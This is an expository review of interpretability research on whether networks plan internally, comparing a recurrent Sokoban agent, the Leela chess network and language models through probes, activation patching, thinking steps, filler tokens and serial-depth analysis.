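# Planning in recurrent game agents and in language models: the evidence compared

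## Three kinds of network and what counts as planning

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out a sequence of actions before taking the first one. Programmers have usually written the planner by hand. A search procedure generates possible sequences, a model of the environment predicts where each would lead, and the program takes the first step of the best one. The game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero combine this kind of search with a neural network. Researchers have since asked whether a network without a hand-written planner can learn one during training and carry it out in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

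Much of the evidence comes from three kinds of network: a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, and large language models such as Claude, Gemma and Qwen. They differ in how many sequential steps of computation they can run before they act, and in what they keep afterwards. Researchers studying them also use "planning" to mean different things, so a finding of planning in one network may be a weaker or stronger claim than in another.

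### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") is a puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player moves one square at a time around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the way, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

Because the player can't pull boxes, some pushes can't be undone. A box in a corner is stuck, since the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never leave it, which makes the level unsolvable unless a free target lies along the same wall. Other traps depend on the order of the pushes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe levels with one box next to a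 target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target first earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the level can no longer be solved. In its general form, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The agent in this research is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a recurrent network that stores numbers and rewrites some of them at every step. In a ConvLSTM the numbers form a grid, and each square's new values depend on the old values in the 3×3 patch around it. The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through them three times per move. Each run is called a tick. At each tick every layer receives an encoding of the current board and its own previous state, and the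 last layer's output goes back into the first layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, which spreads information faster than the patches alone could. After the third tick a small output network turns the final layer's values into a score for each move.

The agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) learns by reinforcement alone. It gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 for every step. Researchers call it model-free because nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a search procedure. It has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

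Two properties of the DRC agent make it convenient to study. First, its state lines up with the board, and the numbers at each grid position relate to the matching square, so researchers can look for a plan square by square. Second, the state carries over from move to move, so researchers can give the agent extra time by showing it the same board again and ignoring the action it picks. Each repetition is a thinking step and adds three ticks.

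### Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in the style of AlphaZero. It normally runs a tree search in which a neural network suggests promising moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the move-choosing network without the search, and they call this network Leela. It takes in one position, runs once and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

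Leela is a transformer, like today's language models. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each item in its input and revises these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention moves information between items, and a further step reworks each vector separately. Leela's items are the 64 squares of the board, and any square's vector can draw on any other's. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It scores a move using only two vectors from the last layer, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that Leela would also keep information about *future* moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

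Leela keeps nothing between moves. The next position is a fresh input, and the network has to compute again whatever it computed about the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

### Language models

A decoder-only language model is a transformer whose items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the order of the text. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model uses the last layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is a forward pass. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small model with 26 layers.

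Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) explain in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that stacking layers restricts what a model can reuse. Through attention, a vector at one layer feeds the next layer up, at its own position and at later ones. Suppose a 26-layer model has computed a rhyme word by layer 20, at the end of the first line of a couplet. Later positions can read that result only from layer 21 upwards, which leaves six layers to use it. The model can pass information back to the lower layers only through the token it writes, which enters the next pass at the bottom.

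Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, apply the same point to chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before an answer. In a transformer, any long enough series of computing steps has to pass through that text at some point.

### How many steps in sequence

For a single move, DRC(3,3) runs 3 × 3 = 9 layers in sequence, fewer than Leela's 15. Leela's chain stays at 15 layers, but the DRC agent starts each move from the state in which it ended the last one, so its chain grows by nine layers with every move. The median solution in its training levels takes 30 moves, by which point the chain is 270 layers long.

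A language model runs through all its layers once per token. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information travels at most L steps within one forward pass of a model with L layers, and writing T tokens puts T passes in sequence. A 26-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning can thus chain up to 2,600 layers, provided that the result carried from the end of one pass to the start of the next fits into a single token.

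Layers are a crude unit for such comparisons. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step counts as a layer and whether attention is "deeper" than a plain linear layer. They instead measure circuit depth, which is the longest path from input to output, counted in simple operations, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is the longest such path between two points that a person can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, so they compute upper bounds. For the Gemma 3 family at maximum text length, the bounds range from 4,490 operations in the 1B model to 11,662 in the 27B model.

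In the same analysis, the opaque depth of a transformer with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), and that of a network built from recurrent layers grows in proportion to (L + T) log D. Doubling the length of a long text therefore barely deepens the transformer but nearly doubles the depth of the recurrent network. In the recurrent networks that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, a path can move up to the next layer or on to the next step but cannot return to a lower layer, so the numbers of layers and steps add. The depth of a DRC agent grows faster still because its last layer feeds its first, which makes the two numbers multiply.

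Complexity theory gives one reason to expect depth to matter for planning. Under widely held conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass. But the theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it does not rule out looking a few moves ahead in 15 layers or planning a single rhyme word in 26. Tirosh and colleagues observed the limit in a two-layer transformer that had to track a series of shuffles of five objects. It was at chance from 12 shuffles onwards, while a version with a learned feedback channel solved 12 without error. Designers can also add depth to full-size language models, for instance by running the same block of layers repeatedly before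 each token (recurrent-depth models). *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) forecasts that depth will grow slowly in standard transformers but may increase greatly in architectures that reason in their activations.

The loops also differ in how much information they carry forward. Each DRC layer stores 64 numbers per square. On a 10×10 board that makes 6,400 per layer and 19,200 across the three layers, all of which carry over to the next move. A written token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, so it carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, which takes up 40,960 bits at 16 bits per number. At that precision the whole DRC state would hold 307,200 bits.

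These figures are capacities, and a plan needs far less. A box-pushing plan that puts one of five labels (up, down, left, right, never) on each of the 64 playable squares takes 64 × log₂ 5, or about 149 bits, which nine tokens could hold in principle. Written state tends to take many more tokens than the minimum. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a state of 110 to 281 bits would fit into 7 to 17 tokens, yet the most compact natural-language version that a reader model could still decode took about 20 tokens for each component of the state. A language model also keeps its old activations, which hold far more than its tokens do, but they cannot re-enter at the first layer.

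### Reading and changing activations

Four methods recur in this research. The first is the probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. In Sokoban, the fact might be the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. Bush and colleagues' probe takes the 32 cell-state numbers at that square in one layer, multiplies them by a learned vector for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. They also train a probe on the raw board to check how well it can predict the answer without the network's activations. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, because probes can decode information that plays no part in a model's output, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. For this reason, the other three methods all intervene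 on the network.

Activation patching needs two runs on slightly different inputs. Jenner and colleagues take a chess puzzle, change one detail so that Leela's top move changes, and run the original puzzle again with the activation at one square and one layer copied in from the altered version. If the winning move loses most of its probability, the output depended on information in the replaced activation. They select changes that disrupt Leela's output but hardly affect a weaker network's, because they expect shallow rules of thumb to miss the difference.

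In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations. The direction can be a probe's vector. For example, adding the vector for "left" at a box's square should make the agent push the box left. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that lifts the probe's score above a threshold. In language models, the direction often belongs to a feature, one of thousands of components that an auxiliary network breaks the activations into. Researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely. Subtracting its direction suppresses the feature.

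Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and the component can be as small as one attention weight. Both ablation and strong steering can push a network into states it never entered in training, and damage to the output then proves little. Researchers therefore often repeat the intervention with random directions or components for comparison.

### What different researchers require

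Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. In a language model, the plan can be a single future word that the text has to reach. Look-ahead means using a representation of future moves to choose the present move, whether or not the network compares alternatives. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting one. Latent planning is planning in a language model's activations, without a written plan.

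Five research groups have turned such ideas into criteria. The table applies them to two cases that Hanna and Ameisen raise as tests of the concept: a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin".

| Source and term | What must hold | Must the network compare alternatives? | 0, 2, 4, 6 | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues: causally represented plan | A simple probe can read future actions from the present state, and editing the state changes the actions as the probe predicts | No | Possibly | Yes |
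| Jenner and colleagues: look-ahead | The network represents future moves of the best line, and its present output depends on them | No | No | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | A representation of a word causes the model to write it two or more tokens later (forward) and to write a context that fits it (backward) | No | No | Forward only |
| Nainani and colleagues: planning | A feature favours a later word (future-token encoding); suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word (precursor influence) | No | No | No |
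| Bush and colleagues: planning | The agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence | Not strictly; improving one bad plan is enough | No | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: search | The network generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best | Yes | No | No |

A probe on the counting model would predict later numbers very well, because 6 and 8 follow from whatever represents 4. Some earlier work on language models treated this kind of success as evidence of planning, and Hanna and Ameisen use the example to reject that standard. Adding a causal test might not rule out the counting model either. If the network stores the current number, an edit that turns 4 into 5 changes the probe's forecast to 7, 9, 11 and changes the printed numbers to match. But the number the model prints now doesn't depend on the numbers it will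 print later. It prints 2 because 0 came before, and it would still print 2 and 4 if a researcher suppressed any representation of the upcoming 6.

The Texas case is harder to dismiss because a model may well have a representation of Austin active at the word "Texas", and ablating it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That meets the forward condition and, with a suitable probe, would also meet the definition of a causally represented plan. But "is" would follow "Texas" whichever city were the capital, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin". Nainani and colleagues would also exclude such a feature, since suppressing it doesn't change the next token. They use "improvisation" to mean reaching the right token without preparing for it. They also have a "can't say" category for cases where the later word is already in the prompt or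 where steering produces gibberish.

The definition of a causally represented plan still suits Sokoban, the game Taufeeque and colleagues wrote it for. The game's difficulty makes up for much of what the wording leaves out, because no simple rule predicts from the current board which pushes will come 20 moves later. Bush and colleagues use their raw-input probe to check for such a rule. In the counting model, the same probe would show that the last printed number predicts the next ones as well as any activation does. The definition causes problems when someone applies it to a task like counting, where the future is easy to predict.

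Even criteria for the same kind of network can conflict. Hanna and Ameisen's main example of latent planning is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" where it would otherwise write "a", the example meets both of their conditions. But read literally, another research group's definition of planning excludes it. That definition requires precursor influence, which means a change in at least one token *between* the next token and the planned one, and there is no token between "an" and "accountant".

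The dispute over Sokoban agents is about whether they search. Bush and colleagues say their agent forms a route, abandons it and forms a better one, which they take as a sign of evaluation. They describe the process as resembling a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that a nearly identical agent does not search, because they found no sign that it holds rival plans at the same time or assigns a value to each. Both groups could be right, because an agent that repeatedly repairs a single plan meets Bush and colleagues' criteria but does not search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it.

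A finding of forward planning alone, or of a causally represented plan, is therefore the weakest of these claims. It means that the network represents information about its future output and that this representation has effects. Look-ahead and backward planning add that the future item shapes what comes before it. Writing "an" for the sake of "accountant" has the same structure as playing a first move for the sake of the third. (Jenner and colleagues count each side's move separately, so the third move is the player's next one, after the opponent's reply.) Neither requires the network to consider a second option. Evaluation is a further claim, and selection among competing plans is the strongest. The claims also differ in scope. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for certain positions, mostly hard tactical ones, while saying in general that an agent plans suggests that it does so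 routinely.

### "Forward" and "backward"

All three literatures use the words "forward" and "backward", but with different meanings. In Sokoban, they describe directions along a route on the board. Forward extension lengthens a path from the box onwards, and backward extension lengthens it from the target back towards the box. In chess, they refer to time in the game. Jenner and colleagues describe attention as moving information "backward in time" when it carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, all within a single run of the network. In language models, they distinguish two effects of one representation, with "forward" referring to its effect on the later word itself and "backward" to its effect on the words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise treats planning for a goal word as a process with a forward and a backward stage.

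In both the chess and language-model senses of "backward", a later item influences an earlier choice. The Sokoban sense does not require this, because an agent could extend a path backward from a target to the box without the finished path affecting its next move.

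## Giving a network more time to compute

The first evidence that a Sokoban network might plan came from its behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed three behavioural signs of planning: coping with unfamiliar positions, learning from relatively little data, and performing better with more time to compute. The DRC agent showed all three, and later work on its internal plans started from the third. A network that only maps each board to a learned response should gain nothing from processing the same board again.

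### Thinking steps

Guez and colleagues gave the agent up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. Five trained networks played the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, and the extra steps raised the share they solved by about 5%. A plain LSTM, which is recurrent but has no grid-shaped state, did not improve, so recurrence alone doesn't produce the effect. The medium levels were a favourable test because Guez and colleagues had built that set from levels that a small DRC agent failed ten times in a row when they wiped its state before every move.

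Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps improved the performance of their own DRC(3,3) by 4.7%, and that performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that the agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. Much of the gain came from avoiding greedy pushes. In the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps moves one box to the right, then blocks a third box from its target while moving a second. With six thinking steps, it places the second box first and leaves room for the others.

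Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the agent with A\*, a search algorithm that continues from the position with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. If the agent searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more positions. They report no correlation between the two, although they describe a weak one towards the end of the plotted range. This is evidence against the agent using A\* with their estimate, which adds up each box's distance to its nearest target. They acknowledge that the agent could still be searching with a different estimate.

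### What the extra time changes

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes and used probes to decode its plan after each tick. They measured each plan's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly predicted moves and is 100% when the plan matches what the agent later does. The score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

Bush and colleagues then varied the length of the corridor in levels where an early push onto the near target blocks the way to the far box. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew from the far box toward the entrance over successive steps. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent no longer planned to block the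 corridor with the near box and instead planned to move it out of the way. In a separate set of 200 such levels, the agent solved none without thinking time and most with it. The researchers could also replace the thinking time by writing the missing step of the plan into the agent's state.

They interpret the corridor results as a search that reaches further with more time, but a simpler process would fit the numbers just as well. Beyond the shortest corridors, each additional thinking step, or three ticks, extends the agent's reach by about four squares, as would happen if a single path lengthened at a steady rate until it conflicted with the push planned at the entrance. A corridor has no branches, so a search would have no alternatives to compare there. A better test would keep the solution length fixed and vary the number of plausible routes, since an agent that compares rival plans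 should then need more time on levels with more routes.

The A\* comparison comes closest to such a test, because A\* tends to expand more positions when more routes look promising. The result was mostly negative, which favours the view that the network repairs one plan rather than searching through many. The harm from too much thinking also favours repair, because a search that kept the best plan it had found would not fail levels it had solved with less time. In a collection of human-designed levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level took 128 steps to solve. Neither observation is decisive, since a learned search could also be unreliable outside the conditions of its training. Gains from extra time don't distinguish repair from search either, because more time helps any procedure that approaches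 its answer in stages.

Bush and colleagues also asked when the benefit appears during training. They saved the agent after every million transitions (moves in the game) for the first 50 million of 250 million. For each saved version, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Versions whose plans the probes could decode better also gained more from the extra time. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because almost everything about a network improves early in training. A more specific correlation is that the gain in levels solved was larger in versions whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks.

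Later in training, the benefit of extra computing time stops tracking the agent's general skill. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the benefit appeared within 70 million steps, and it peaked at around 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium levels, even as the agent kept improving on the medium ones. They suggest that the agent had learned when to take extra time without being given any.

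### Pacing

Without intervention, the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and the loop leaves the board unchanged, so training should have removed pacing unless it brought some benefit. They proposed that the benefit is more time to compute, since a loop of four moves adds 12 ticks.

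By a rough calculation, pacing at the start of every level would lose points. Six steps of walking lower the score by 0.6 points. If they raised the success rate by 4.7%, as six thinking steps do on medium levels, the gain on a reward of 10 would be about half a point at most. The agent should therefore pace mainly where its plan is poor.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after merging those that overlapped. Most began within the first five moves, when plans are generally poor and improve quickly whether or not the agent paces. On hard levels, the researchers controlled for timing by pairing each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of a randomly chosen episode where the agent was not in a cycle. The decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% for steps outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points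 per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and 1.37 outside them. The pairing rules out timing as the explanation for the faster improvement, but the agent may pace on harder levels, where a worse plan has more room to improve.

Experiments with thinking steps help answer that objection. When the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The levels were the same, so their difficulty or layout cannot fully explain those cycles. The cycles must also depend on how much computation the agent has already done.

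Next, when the agent was about to start a cycle, the researchers instead gave it one thinking step for each move in the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent's next 30 or more moves then followed the same path it had taken after the cycle. For those levels, this rules out the possibility that the walking itself mattered, for instance by showing the network its own figure on different squares.

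The cycles could still have been aimless wandering by an agent with no finished plan, and any delay would reduce such wandering too. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an added "do nothing" action. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for doing nothing was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the training run. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agent stood still. The total number of steps in cycles, including the idle ones, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so standing still had replaced walking. There would be no reason for aimless wandering to depend on the penalty. However, the retrained agents were not perfect copies of the original, and the share of levels they solved fell from 70% to 60% as the penalty for idling decreased.

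The experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues support the claim that training favoured delay when the plan was unfinished. This is narrower than their own claim that most of the pacing is deliberate. A probe for whether the agent is currently in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicts a cycle, so the network may not clearly represent that it is pacing. Some of the cycles that remain after the thinking steps may also be accidental.

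### The same test in Leela and language models

Leela keeps nothing between runs, so showing it the same position again gives the same output. Running the engine's tree search would give it more time, but the planning would then happen outside the network. The network's inability to use extra time is not evidence against look-ahead in Leela. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent Sokoban network, which cannot use thinking steps either, and a probe could still decode a plan from it.

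The nearest equivalent for language models is to place filler between the question and the answer. Filler consists of tokens without relevant content, such as dots or counting sequences. Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in 2023 and found that the dots did not improve the models' answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only when trained on examples tailored to the task.

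Larger models that had no such training have since benefited from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions they had to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
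| Add two recalled facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name (the last letter of the capital of Haryana) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help at all, which rules out prompt length as the cause of the gain. This result is expected in a transformer whose positions can read only what precedes them. However, another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

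Brauer and colleagues also found the intermediate results in the activations at the filler positions. In the task with two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. To test whether the answer depended on this content, they copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

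This hidden computation differs from a DRC agent's thinking steps. Each thinking step lengthens the chain of computation by nine layers, whereas a dot only adds another column of activations beside the existing ones. The chain stays about one forward pass long because the token that could carry a result back to the lower layers is always a dot. Brauer and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On the equations, the intermediate results appeared across the filler in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore tests whether a model can use more parallel computation. The gains are not evidence of planning, because none of the four tasks requires a sequence of future actions.

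In other experiments, results depended on the model, the type of filler and the prompt. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. But the best type and amount of filler differed between models, and the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal names, fruits or colours cut accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero. The animal names also made the model produce extremely long outputs instead of short answers, so the drop doesn't measure its ability to multiply. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored zero with or without filler.

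### Longer written reasoning

Ordinary written reasoning, unlike filler, lengthens the chain of computation. Comparing accuracy with the length of the reasoning can mislead about the benefit, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. For one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but this alone doesn't show that longer reasoning does harm.

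Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed much of this bias by sampling many answers to the same question and pairing a shorter answer with one that took the same approach but had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers to competition mathematics problems were 0.5 percentage points less accurate, which is close to no difference. Longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate in a group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and some models without reasoning training gained more on school-level word problems. The researchers also labelled the extra text without knowing which answer was right. Restating and elaborating made no difference, but checking a result was more common in the longer answers that succeeded where the shorter ones failed.

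In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote reasoning in short and long versions with the same steps and masked all the numbers. Models did better with the long versions, typically by a few points in the main comparisons, but filler of the same length produced none of this gain. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Brauer and colleagues. Their models were given no reasoning, so the filler positions were the only extra room for intermediate results, whereas Wang and Reid's models were already given an outline of the solution.

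Wang and Reid compare only answers that take the same approach, so they exclude any benefit from finding a better one. This matters for planning because extra time helps in Sokoban largely by letting the agent change its plan, for instance by giving up a greedy first push. Their result shows that extra words add little once the approach is fixed, but it leaves open whether a model gains from more time to choose the approach.

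Even a clear gain from longer reasoning would not show where the planning takes place. A model might write down a candidate plan, read it back, notice a flaw and write a better one, keeping the plan in the text throughout. Or it might settle on a plan in its activations and use the text mainly to report it, while the extra positions give it more room to compute. Accuracy would rise with length in both cases. The DRC agent doesn't have this ambiguity. It writes nothing during a thinking step and the board stays the same, so any improvement in the plan must be in its internal state. Replacing a language model's reasoning with filler is not an equivalent test, because it removes both the text and the only route by which results can return to the lower layers. A model that gains nothing from filler may still plan internally between one written step and the next.

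## Reading future moves and words from a network's activations

Gains from extra computing time suggest that a network prepares something before it acts. To find out what, researchers train probes to predict the network's later behaviour from its earlier activations. How much a good score shows depends on what the probe is trained to predict, which activations it receives and which simpler predictor it is compared with.

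### Sokoban: a label for every square

Bush and colleagues gave every square of the board two labels: the direction in which a box will next leave the square, and the side from which the agent will next step onto it. Either label can be "never". Because the labels depend on the agent's later moves, the researchers let it finish each level before labelling the earlier boards. A square's labels can change from move to move. For example, once a box has left the square, the box label describes the next box to leave it, or becomes "never" if no other box will.

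Their smallest probe reads one square in one layer after the last tick of a move. It has 32 weights for each of the five answers, or 160 parameters in total. A larger version also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

On many boards, the agent leaves many squares untouched, so a probe that always answered "never" would often be right. The researchers therefore scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible answers. A probe that always answers "never" gets zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 cannot exceed 20%.

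The baseline probe on the raw board receives seven numbers per square, which describe what is on it. The probes on the agent's activations did far better. Adding the surrounding squares barely helped these probes but improved the baseline considerably. This makes sense if the network has already gathered the relevant information from the rest of the board and stored the result at the square. Scores differed little between the three layers.

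This baseline is a linear classifier that sees at most nine squares, so beating it rules out simple local rules, such as one based on a wall next to a box. The classifier cannot follow a corridor to a distant target, so beating it doesn't rule out a more elaborate rule of thumb that uses the whole board. A large network trained on the raw board would be a much stronger baseline, but it might learn to solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then reveal little about the agent. Small probes are useful for the same reason, since a probe with 160 parameters is too small to solve Sokoban itself.

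Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five moves of each episode because the plan is still forming then. Their probes receive 192 numbers per square, with 32 from the cell state and 32 from the output of each of the three layers. The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. A probe for the direction the agent will take when it leaves each square reached an F1 score of 72.3%. The agent's route may be harder to predict because it can often walk around a box on either side without changing the solution.

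Other probes predicted which box the agent would push next (74.2%) and which target it would fill next (54.3%). A probe for the value of each plan failed, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that the agent compares plans, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in another form.

The labels in both studies describe what the agent will do, whether or not it is right. A good probe should therefore predict the agent's mistakes as readily as its correct actions, so researchers can study the agent's own plan separately from the correct one.

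Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to choose the agent's moves. The agent's output network accepts only a 10×10 board, because its input is a fixed-length list of the numbers for all squares. The recurrent layers apply the same operation at every square, so they can run on a board of any size. When the researchers replaced the output network with probes, the agent solved a level of 13×17 squares. Playing a level is a harder test than accuracy on recorded games, since one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The result shows that the recurrent layers had worked out enough of the solution for a simple readout to act on, but not that the original output network uses the same information.

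### Leela: the third move

A chess move connects two squares, so Jenner and colleagues built a probe that compares pairs of squares. They labelled each puzzle with the third move of the principal variation. The probe first predicts the square where this move lands:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

Here t₁ is the landing square of the first move, which the researchers take from Leela's output, and t₃ is the landing square of the third. The vector h_y holds the 768 activations at square y after a given layer. The learned matrices U and V each reduce a vector to 32 numbers, and the dot product measures how well the two results match. The constant c is a learned bias, and the softmax turns the scores for the 64 squares into probabilities. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, predicts the square from which the piece starts, given the square where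 it lands. The researchers train the two probes separately, but in testing the second uses the landing square predicted by the first.

The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. The researchers modeled it on how an attention head compares squares, after noticing a head that often linked the landing squares of the first and third moves. Each of the two probes has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 in the smallest Sokoban probe.

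The first probe found the landing square in 92% of test puzzles when it read the activations after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even a random network preserves enough information about the position for a probe to learn some regularities. The rise from 15% to 92% must come from what Leela learned in training.

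Leela learned more than look-ahead, however. Its activations might mark a square as a weak point near the enemy king without representing any move to it. The third move of a puzzle may often land on such a square, which would make the move's destination predictable from the activations even without look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues made this less likely by keeping only puzzles in which a much smaller chess network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less, so the patterns that network had learned were not enough to find the moves.

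They also required Leela to give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the small network to do the same for the opponent's reply. This leaves positions with an almost forced line that Leela finds. Without such a filter, no probe could reliably predict the third move, because it would depend on how the opponent replied. The 92% therefore applies to about 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles and not to ordinary positions, many of which have no single best continuation.

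Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, trained probes to predict moves further ahead. In one group of seven-move puzzles, accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly above that of a random network. All these moves came from the same puzzles, so the decline cannot be due to having fewer examples of later moves. Cruz concludes that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, but the probe provides little evidence that it considers the seventh.

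In a group of five-move puzzles, the probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although they were less accurate on the opponent's second reply (move four) than on the player's move after it. Probes on the random network also did comparatively well on the first two moves, so part of the accuracy on those moves comes from the position itself.

### Language models: words later in the text

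In *Future Lens*, an early study of language models, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single vector reveals about the tokens after the next one. For example, a model given "Madison Square Garden is located in" should continue with "New", and the vector at "in" might also reveal "York". They used GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. Their most successful method was to copy the vector into a second run of the model, on an artificial prompt optimised to bring out the later tokens. At some layers, this recovered later tokens with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each token only from the one before it.

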